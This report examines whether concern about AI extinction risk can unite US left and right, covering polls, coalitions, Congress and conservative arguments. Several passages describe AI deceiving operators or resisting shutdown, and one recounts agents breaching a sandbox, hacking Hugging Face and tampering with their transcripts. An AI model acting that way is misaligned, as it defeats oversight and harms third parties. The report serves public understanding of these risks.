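# Can concern about AI extinction risk unite left and right in the United States?

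## Who are the possible allies, and what would they be allied for?

On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, the nationalist strategist who served in Donald Trump's first White House, spoke from the same stage in Washington to demand curbs on artificial intelligence (AI). They oppose each other on most other questions. According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), they also had little in common on how to regulate AI, so it is unclear what their shared alarm could achieve.

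Their subject was AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, especially from systems that people cannot control. The gravest of these harms is extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable AI models. Lawmakers call such a company a frontier developer and usually define the term by computing power or revenue. Some of these companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Some bills define that word differently, and in 2026 some Republicans began to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general.

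Public warnings came well before most politicians took an interest. Wright and Fenster (2025), in *The Intra-MAGA fight over AI*, count three prominent open statements since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The first, in March 2023, called for a six-month pause in training powerful language models. The second, in May 2023, ranked the danger of extinction from AI with that of nuclear war. The third, in October 2025, opposed building superintelligence without confidence that it would be safe, and Bannon signed it. Members of Congress have since drafted many bills, but in early December 2026 they had no clear consensus on the core of a law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

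### Why some researchers fear extinction

The argument has several steps, and sceptics reject different ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with people able to regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. For that to happen, the systems would have to be able to defeat oversight, for instance by hiding what they do, planning over long periods and copying themselves to other computers. They would also need a tendency to use those abilities against people's intentions. And people would have to deploy them where they could do damage, such as with access to power grids or cloud computing.

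Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour rather than writing its goals line by line, so what it learns can differ from what they meant. In one experiment that the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Even without any hatred of people, a far more capable system with a similarly wrong goal might deceive its operators or resist shutdown, because either would help it keep pursuing that goal.

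How people would then die is conjecture. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, named engineered viruses and cyberattacks among the possible causes, according to IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He called a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

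Speed could make all of this harder to manage. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a feedback loop in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and build better systems, which enlarges the automated workforce again. The group includes Hinton and Bengio, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Whether the loop accelerates depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI has taken over all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the growing workforce outruns the rising difficulty of new discoveries, and fades if *r* is below 1. The estimates they cite, from limited historical data, lie between 1.2 and 1.9, though shortages of computing power or slow training runs could still hold progress back. They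 worry about control because people who no longer do the research lose both the opportunity and the skill to notice faults, while a faulty system could corrupt its successors.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not operate on their own for long enough to cause loss of control. Chan and colleagues recount that in July, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take cybersecurity tests in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. This was far from an irreversible loss of control, let alone extinction, but it makes it harder to argue that AI systems evade oversight only in the laboratory.

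How worried researchers seem depends a good deal on the question they are asked. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the December 2024 survey, published in September 2026, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of the worst outcomes, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied. The question also covered more than extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 wording, which asks about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent could therefore answer 10 percent while thinking disempowerment much more likely than extinction.

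RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent of the researchers surveyed were most worried about out-of-control AI that threatens human existence, compared with 11 percent for malicious use and 7 percent for jobs. This doesn't necessarily mean the others dismiss the risk, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at one in ten and still worry more about fraud or unemployment. Political scientists make the same distinction when they separate salience, or how much an issue matters to voters, from which side voters take.

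### Fears that need no runaway system

Several worries about AI are separate from the fear of extinction. When an employer replaces clerks with software, the software is doing what its owner wants. Monopoly puts too much control in too few hands, whereas the extinction argument is about AI that nobody controls. Biased software already treats some job applicants and borrowers unfairly. Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, can raise household electricity bills whether or not the AI is safe. Parents worry about chatbots that pose as friends. Some of these "companions" have tens of millions of users, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the evidence on loneliness and emotional dependence is early and mixed.

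People can see these harms, count them and sue over them, and a legislature that acts late can still repair some of the damage, which it could not do after an extinction. People who take extinction risk seriously therefore want governments to act before the evidence is complete, which is always hard to ask of legislators. Some critics of AI object to the request itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their complaint that speculative scenarios draw attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

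A senator who warns of AI catastrophe may not mean extinction, because the word is also used for much smaller harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, put the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 above 10 percent for both unemployment and environmental harm, even with practical countermeasures. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars. One House bill sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, the Hindustan Times reported in September 2026.

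### Agreement at the centre and agreement at the edges

A "bipartisan" measure has supporters in both parties, often near the political centre. The infrastructure law of 2021 is a typical case. In the Senate, every Democrat and nineteen Republicans voted for it. In the House, most Republicans and six of the most left-wing Democrats voted against it.

A left-right coalition joins members from the outer wings of both parties, often for different reasons and against their leaders. In July 2013 Justin Amash, a libertarian Republican, and John Conyers, a liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to stop the National Security Agency from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The House rejected it 217 to 205. Ninety-four Republicans and 111 Democrats supported it, while the leaders of both parties opposed it. Such an alliance works best on a single yes-or-no vote, where members need not agree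 on their reasons. They would have to agree on dozens of clauses to pass a law that sets up tests, penalties and an agency to enforce them.

Sanders and Bannon are both populists from the outer wings. Populism sets ordinary people against a self-serving elite, and it has left and right forms. In *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, Bannon told Chung and Steele that his version focuses on the common man and woman. AI populists, according to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), regard AI as a project that billionaires are forcing on an unwilling public. Someone can hold that view without believing that AI will ever be intelligent enough to kill people.

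### The groups

*Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) describes four camps on the right that were competing for Trump's attention in January 2026: technology accelerationists, populists, pro-family conservatives and people concerned with national security. The accelerationists correspond roughly to the tech right, the investors, executives and officials allied with Trump who want light regulation of AI. Other Republicans take a similar position because they distrust regulation in general. The left is also divided, and the AI-safety organisations span left and right without fitting neatly into either.

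| Group | What it fears most | What it wants from government |
|---|---|---|
| Populist right (Steve Bannon) | Lost jobs, rule by technology "oligarchs" | Curbs on AI companies, a complete break with China on AI |
| Religious conservatives (with the pro-family movement) | Harm to children, family life and human dignity | Protection for minors, a say for religious communities |
| China hawks (Senator Josh Hawley) | Chinese use of American chips and research | Bans on exports and on investment in Chinese AI |
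| Tech right (Marc Andreessen) | Rules that slow American companies | Light regulation, one national standard |
| Free-market Republicans (Speaker Mike Johnson) | Hasty regulation, defeat by China | Self-policing by companies |
| Progressive left (Bernie Sanders) | Billionaire power, lost jobs, loss of human control | A ban on superintelligence, the break-up of leading AI companies |
| Labour unions | Lost jobs, weaker pay, surveillance at work | Bargaining rights over AI, limits on automated management |
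| Centrist Democrats (Senator John Hickenlooper) | Security threats, unaccountable companies | Outside testing and clear rules, with room for innovation |
| AI-safety organisations (Future of Life Institute) | Loss of control, up to extinction | Anything from compulsory audits to a halt in frontier development |

Some individuals fit more than one of these rows. Hawley is a China hawk, but he also objected when Trump moved against state AI laws. Sanders speaks of AI escaping human control, but in Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells 'crazy' implications for warfare and humanity* (2025) he focused on robot soldiers, teenagers' AI companions and the enrichment of a few billionaires. Only the AI-safety organisations put loss of control and extinction ahead of everything else, and they disagree about what should be done. According to AP, one institute supports compulsory audits, while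 a new campaign, Irreplaceable, wants all frontier development to stop.

A camp's size does not match its influence either. Tim Estes, who runs a company that sells child-safety technology, told Mitchell that the three sceptical camps on the right make up more than 80 percent of Trump's base. He is not a neutral observer and cited no count. Bannon, who is in one of those camps, conceded that the accelerationists were by far the strongest on paper because of their hold on White House technology policy.

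### What a bill needs

A bill normally starts in a House or Senate committee, where the chair can let it die without a vote. In November 2026, Hickenlooper proposed a special Senate committee on AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said it made no sense to take the subject away from existing committees, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Cruz also hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

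After committee, a bill needs a simple majority in the House, where the Speaker largely decides which bills come to the floor. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate before a final vote. The president can then sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 seats to 173 in the House. If every member votes and no Democrat defects, they can pass a bill in the House without Republicans, but they need four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. To override a veto, they need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. They may need those votes because Trump has called the idea of AI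 destroying humanity a hoax.

On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that also deals with the electricity costs of data centres. That vote did not guarantee the bill's passage. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), amendments and a vote on final passage were still to come.

### Why the states matter

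States make AI law as well as Congress. California and New York both require frontier developers to report safety incidents, and a company that sells across the country has to follow the rules of large states. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Broad preemption removes state rules on a subject even where they are stricter than the federal ones. Floor preemption overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states can still pass stricter laws.

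The difference can turn supporters of regulation against a federal safety bill. A Senate draft of September 2026 would have let Washington block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Whether that is a gain depends on how much one trusts the federal government to use its new power. By contrast, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking a House bill in November to override only less strict state laws, according to Lau and colleagues.

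Party alone does not determine whether someone wants the states or Washington to regulate AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel at which Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, defended state regulation. He would have Washington handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, replied that conflicting definitions and duties burden small companies most.

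### Fear, remedy, vote

Any claim that left and right are uniting over AI conflates three questions: whether people share the fear, whether they share a remedy, and whether they will vote for it.

Possible allies may not even share a fear of extinction. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a free-market conservative writes that Sanders's concerns mirror his own, then lists the power of technology companies, automation and privacy, but not human extinction. Bannon signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, but told the Washington audience in September, "We're not doomers."

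The Blaze columnist distrusts sweeping regulation, so he expects to disagree with Sanders quickly about remedies. Sanders and Bannon disagree even more clearly. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wants a treaty with Beijing to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American technology altogether.

A politician who accepts both the danger and the remedy may still vote no because party leaders object or voters care more about something else. Issue ownership, voters' belief that one party handles an issue better than the other, is another obstacle, because a party has little reason to help pass a law for which its rival will get the credit. Money can also influence the vote. Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules, is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate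 its spending with candidates. Its backers include Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Anthropic, which would itself have to obey new rules, backs a group that campaigns for regulation.

The Senate provided an example within two weeks of the Washington event. Senators from both parties had been negotiating a safety bill, but on 29 September Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether they could even introduce one before the election.

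## Do Republican and Democratic voters see AI risk differently?

Voters in both parties are uneasy about AI, and most voters in each think the government has done too little to regulate it. Democrats have recently become the more worried party. The parties differ little on privacy and children's safety but more on extinction. Disliking chatbots, wanting new laws and expecting AI to kill people are separate views, so a majority that holds one may not hold the others.

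### General concern

Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan institute that pays for its own surveys, asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In its June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited (Anderson and Bishop, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025). Both figures include independents who lean towards the party.

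Since 2021, Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI, but the share of Republicans who said so fell by 9 points after 2023. The Democratic share rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and kept rising. Among all adults, the share rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent by June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Most of the increase among people over 30 came before 2023, while concern among younger adults has kept rising.

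By October 2026, Democrats had become more negative about AI than Republicans, at least on the blunter question of whether it was good or bad for society. In an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 63 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans said it was bad, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Most Republicans (57 percent) said AI was good for them personally, while most Democrats (55 percent) said it was bad for them.

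The parties look closer when a pollster offers a middle answer. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults in June and July what impact AI would have on the country over ten years. Forty-one percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected a negative impact, and about a third of each party expected equal amounts of good and bad. Nearly all of ABC's respondents picked a side. Timing may also explain part of the difference between the polls, because Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax by the time of ABC's poll.

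Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their opinions of AI companies. In the Harris Poll's 2024 ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Axios (2026) reports that the gap was 12 points in 2026. A February YouGov (2026) survey for the Economist also found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI, though a minority in each party did.

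Democrats and Republicans differ more about AI's effects on the environment and inequality than about its effects on privacy and children's safety. In Annenberg's poll, 74 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans expected AI to damage privacy, and the gap on children's safety online was also nine points (66 to 57). The gap was 16 points on jobs and 21 on the environment. In ABC's poll, 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of greater economic inequality. The parties have fought over the environment and inequality for decades, so voters may be applying their existing party loyalties to AI. The parties did not differ on medical research, which 57 percent of each expected AI to help.

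### Regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In the summer of 2026, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said "too little", up from 77 and 53 percent, respectively, in February and March. Another 31 percent of Republicans said "about the right amount" in the summer, and only 9 percent said "too much". Across the whole sample, the share saying "too little" rose by 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error and so isn't good evidence of a trend.

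Democrats and Republicans differed by only 5 points on whether the AI industry needs regulatory guardrails to remain safe, compared with 22 points on a different question in Annenberg's survey. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters, and 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans thought the guardrails were needed, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026).

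Both questions are about regulation, but they are framed differently. The AI Policy Institute's question used the word "guardrails", which suggests safety, and didn't mention who would set them. Annenberg asked people to judge the government, which in 2026 was Trump's, and some Republicans may have been reluctant to say that it had fallen short. One poll also covered likely voters, while the other covered all adults. An advocate who quotes only the AI Policy Institute's figures will overstate how close the parties are, though Annenberg also found a Republican majority with its less favorable question.

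It is less clear where independents stand. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release on the same spring survey reported that 72 percent of independents answered "too little." The center's later tables, which count people who named no party as independents, put the share at 61 percent.

People can want AI regulated without trusting the regulator. In a separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, Anderson and Bishop found that 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats (54 percent) trusted the European Union to do it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports the same pattern in February 2026 and describes it as a reversal. Democrats want more regulation from a government they trust less, probably because the other party runs it. If so, the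 gap in trust could reverse again after the next presidential election.

In Annenberg's spring survey, 57 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI, while 15 percent of each party wanted the states to do so. Over a third of Republicans were unsure. Support for federal leadership does not mean that voters want federal law to preempt state law, because a person can want the federal government to lead and still want states to be free to go further.

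### Slowing down or stopping

In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters whether AI should be developed carefully, to manage its risks, or rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development (Balara, 2025), even though the question mentioned competition with China, the usual argument for speed. Republicans and conservatives were more likely than Democrats and liberals to choose rapid development, but majorities in every group preferred careful development.

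Other polls found similar results. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In an earlier Fox News poll, six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, and 6 percent thought it was moving too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think it was moving too quickly.

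CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which is close to the fear of losing control. Yet Americans in the poll wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

A ban on superintelligence would fall between a slowdown and a stop, because companies could still build less capable systems. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI in an October study by Bryson Gillette, a communications firm. This doesn't show that most voters want a ban, because some people who dislike what a company is doing would still not make it illegal. It also doesn't show that most Republicans are opposed, because a bare majority of all voters can include only a minority of Republicans.

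### Extinction

In ABC's October poll, 33 percent of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, including 40 percent of Democrats, 34 percent of independents and 24 percent of Republicans. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 percent overall) and of AI eliminating many jobs (65 percent overall).

The results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 76 percent of voters, including 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans, agreed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can agree with that. About a third agreed in the poll that asked about "high risk", which requires a judgement of probability. Wording may not explain the whole difference, because three years of news and a change of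 president separate the two polls. Still, a politician can cite either figure, depending on the case he wants to make.

A question can also leave the time frame vague. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans about extinction within 10 years and within 50, since someone who finds the first absurd can still think the second quite possible.

On the six questions below, the gap between the parties runs from 1 point to 22:

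| Opinion | Poll | Who paid | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | Pew Research Center | 51 | 50 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Annenberg | 41 | 36 |
| AI is bad for society | ABC News, October 2026 | ABC News, Washington Post | 63 | 47 |
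| The industry needs guardrails | Tech.co, published 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 82 | 77 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Annenberg | 80 | 58 |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC News, October 2026 | ABC News, Washington Post | 40 | 24 |

### What local officials thought in 2022 and 2023

Elected officials showed a similar pattern before AI became a subject of national dispute. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that asked the same questions, one of 524 county, town and township officials in spring 2022 and one of 504 a year later, after ChatGPT had come out.

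In 2022, 75 percent of the Democratic officials and 43 percent of the Republican officials agreed that the government should regulate AI. In 2023 the figures were 84 and 68 percent, so the gap had halved from 32 points to 16. The share of all the officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35 to 55 percent.

Hatz and colleagues found that Democratic and Republican officials held similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats gave more support to a wide range of policies, including rules to keep AI systems "safe, robust, and fair". The researchers saw the shift among Republicans after ChatGPT's release as a hopeful sign for bipartisan law, but acknowledged that other events could have contributed to it.

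Newer surveys of the public don't show the gap between the parties closing further. Annenberg measured it at 24 points in spring 2026 and 22 that summer. Those surveys covered ordinary adults and asked a different question, so they can't show that the gap has widened since 2023 either. Most Republicans still support regulation, and this is now true of voters as well as local officials.

### How much AI weighs with voters

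Many voters who think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct do not treat it as a political priority. In a May and June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters by the liberal magazine The Argument, 27 percent thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, points out that 25 percent of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

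In polls by Navigator, a project aligned with Democrats, the share of Americans who name AI as a priority rose from 7 to 21 percent. Such figures depend heavily on how many issues people may choose and whether they see a list.

Direct questions produce much higher numbers. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 percent of voters told the Rainey Center, a think tank, that it was essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But hardly anyone tells a pollster that a clear plan is unimportant, so the 6 percent in The Argument's poll is a better guide to what voters think about when nobody has just raised the subject.

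### What the exit polls can show

In CNN's exit poll in November 2026, 39 percent of voters named the economy as their top concern, 32 percent democracy and 14 percent immigration, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). The remaining 15 percent named health care, foreign policy or crime, so no share of voters was recorded as naming AI.

NBC News asked about the subject directly and got very different results. Twenty-three percent of voters called it "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called it a "major" factor. Together, these voters favoured Democrats 65 to 33. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the question as covering AI and data centres, while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentions only data centres. On either description,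 the answers don't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from voters afraid of extinction.

AI may have won Democrats some votes, but the split doesn't show that it won them the election. The split could look exactly the same if AI had won them no votes. Suppose 100 people decided how to vote long before they had heard of data centres, 54 of them for Democrats and 44 for Republicans. If two-thirds of the Democratic voters and about two-fifths of the Republican voters then tell an interviewer that AI was a major factor, the people who say so will split roughly 65 to 33, even though AI changed nobody's vote.

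Something like this is plausible, because Democrats were already more hostile to AI and so had more reason to mention it. They were also well ahead for other reasons. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* showed them leading 53 to 42 among likely voters in July, and 62 percent of voters in CNN's election-day exit poll disapproved of Trump.

Republican voters are the clearest reason not to read too much into the split. Most of them opposed having a data centre in their own community but voted Republican anyway, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Republican opposition to local data centres had risen from 39 to 54 percent between Annenberg's two surveys of 2026. To find out how many people changed their vote because of AI, a pollster would need to interview the same voters before and after the issue reached them, or compare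 places with a data-centre dispute to similar places without one.

### Which party do voters trust on AI?

For most of 2026, neither party had a clear advantage with voters on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, voters did not believe either party was handling AI well (Smith, 2026, *Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits*). In July, 51 percent of adults said they agreed with neither party's policies on AI (Pew Research Center, 2026).

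A poll can hide this indifference by pressing people to choose. In an April Fox News poll, 51 percent said Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent said Republicans would (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Almost everyone picked a party, presumably including many who would have said "neither" if they could.

Polling suggests that Democrats have since gained an advantage. In an early reading, Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found that 23 percent trusted Democrats on AI and 25 percent trusted Republicans. In a later Navigator survey, 32 percent trusted Democrats more, 23 percent trusted Trump and Republicans more, and 45 percent chose neither side.

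The environmental group Climate Power claims a larger lead. An exit poll it commissioned from Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power has an interest in showing that the issue helps Democrats, and the question was about data centres rather than AI safety.

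### Does it matter who gives the warning?

An experiment could test whether Republican voters would take a warning about extinction more seriously from Bannon than from Sanders, which ordinary polls cannot show. Researchers would give two randomly chosen groups the same text, attribute it to a politician from a different party in each group, and compare the answers. They could also keep the speaker the same and warn one group about extinction and the other about job losses.

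Ordinary surveys offer only suggestive evidence that voters follow their own party's politicians on AI. Hatz and colleagues cite research on other polarised issues in which people tended to do this and gave less weight to the arguments. The fall in Democrats' trust in federal AI regulation under Trump and the growing partisan gap over OpenAI's reputation both fit this pattern. But Democrats may also have reacted to what the government and the companies did.

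Many warnings about AI risk come from scientists. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded from a national survey that AI was not a polarised issue, but found that Republicans and Democrats differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, asked Americans whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. University researchers were among the trusted sources, but one adult in five trusted nobody.

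## Why would politicians who oppose progressive causes worry about AI extinction?

Most conservatives who call for AI safety start from beliefs they held long before ChatGPT. They think that God gave human beings a special place, that some changes cannot be undone, that a nation must control what happens inside its borders, that Silicon Valley has too much power, and that families depend on work. Some of these beliefs lead to a fear of extinction, while others would be reasons to oppose superintelligence even if it were safe.

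### AE Studio's pitch to Republicans

Few of the people who developed the extinction argument were conservatives. In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also researches alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), surveyed alignment researchers and members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Fewer than 2 percent identified as conservative.

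That year the company spent months talking to Republican policymakers, congressional staff and think-tank researchers, in case Trump won. By its own account, the meetings went best when its staff began with technical basics, such as how little researchers understand about what happens inside a model. Stories of weak security at AI laboratories and of Chinese theft also helped. Once the policymakers understood this, they began to suggest measures themselves, including more money for the government's AI safety institute.

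AE Studio told these politicians that preventing extinction was conservative in the most basic sense, because conservatives want to preserve what earlier generations built. It also argued that safety need not slow developers down. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance or money a developer gives up to make a system safe. AE Studio expected a Republican government to reject anything that made American AI less capable, so it hoped for methods with a negative tax, which would make systems both safer and more capable. It therefore asked for a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project rather than restrictions on companies.

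AE Studio is reporting its own success, and it doesn't identify any lawmaker who changed a vote. It also acknowledged that it was asking the government to fund the kind of research it does. Its caution about regulation turned out to be wrong for at least part of the right, because within two years some of Trump's most loyal supporters were asking for much stricter rules.

### The National Conservatism conference

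The National Conservatism conference, or NatCon, brings together conservatives who put nation, religion and family ahead of free markets. JD Vance spoke there before he became vice president. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) reports that earlier conferences treated technology mainly as a matter of censorship, economic concentration and culture. In September 2025, however, several speakers attacked AI itself. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* recounts that on the day Hawley spoke there, Sam Altman of OpenAI was down the street thanking Trump for being "pro-business".

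One of the speakers was Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025), he argues that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. On survival, he said that nobody understands how current models work or how to align them with human interests, and that the heads of the leading AI companies have warned of extinction. He said most AI-safety experts put the chance at 20 percent or more, which is at least double the median answer in the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers in general.

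Miller then stopped discussing extinction, explaining that many people he talks to find it too speculative or too distant. He spent the rest of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He had been warning about AI for a decade, so he was not a conservative whom the AI-safety movement had recently won over. Although he puts the chance of extinction well above 50 percent, he thought other subjects would move this audience more.

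### Human dignity

The religious argument is that God made human beings in his image and gave them a place that nothing else should take. On this view, AI companies that intend to build a mind greater than the human one are making a rival to man, or a false god, and should stop. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said this concern about man's place in the cosmos was the central issue on the right. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's *War Room* podcast, called the project one of the most blasphemous anyone could undertake.

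At NatCon, Senator Josh Hawley attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to exceed human limits. According to *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5* (2025), from his office, he said that people are "creatures—not gods" and that, because there is only one God, no class of men may rule over the rest.

Neither version depends on AI killing anyone, since an obedient superintelligence that cured every disease would still be a rival to man. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute told NatCon that transhumanism was "an existential threat to human dignity", but she was not talking about extinction. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, she says she is not "a complete doomer" and welcomes AI as a tool. She worries more that today's chatbots will corrupt the people who use them.

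Christian leaders also disagree about how much AI development to stop. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who advised Trump, signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Woolf quotes ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 and wanted the AI revolution to accelerate, but "responsibly".

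### Changes that cannot be undone

Conservatives since Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution, have distrusted plans to replace an old order with something untried. Bannon applies this caution to AI. Unlike a bad law, which Congress can repeal, a machine that has become more powerful than its makers cannot be recalled. "You can't unwind this," he told Blaze Media. He also says nobody understands how bad the outcome could be. If a mistake would be permanent and nobody can estimate its size, the people who want to go ahead should first have to show that doing so is safe.

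This conservative argument is the closest to the AI-safety movement's own, because extinction is the clearest case of a loss that nobody can repair. It also fits the October 2025 statement that Bannon signed alongside Prince Harry and two of the scientists who founded modern AI (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*).

However, supporters of faster development can reason the same way, since China's lead might also be permanent if it built superintelligence first. Other conservatives don't think the danger is real. Jon Stokes, the AI entrepreneur who interviewed Bannon for Blaze Media, doesn't believe in superintelligence and compares the talk of demons to ghost stories around a campfire.

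### Sovereignty and security

Mark Beall, who runs government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, makes the national-security case for concern. Beall (2025) told the House committee on competition with China that the United States was in two races, a familiar one for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and an unprecedented one towards superintelligence. A country is secure only if it controls its own most powerful systems, and nobody yet knows how to keep control of a superintelligence. An American superintelligence that escaped control would therefore endanger the United States even if China had lost the race.

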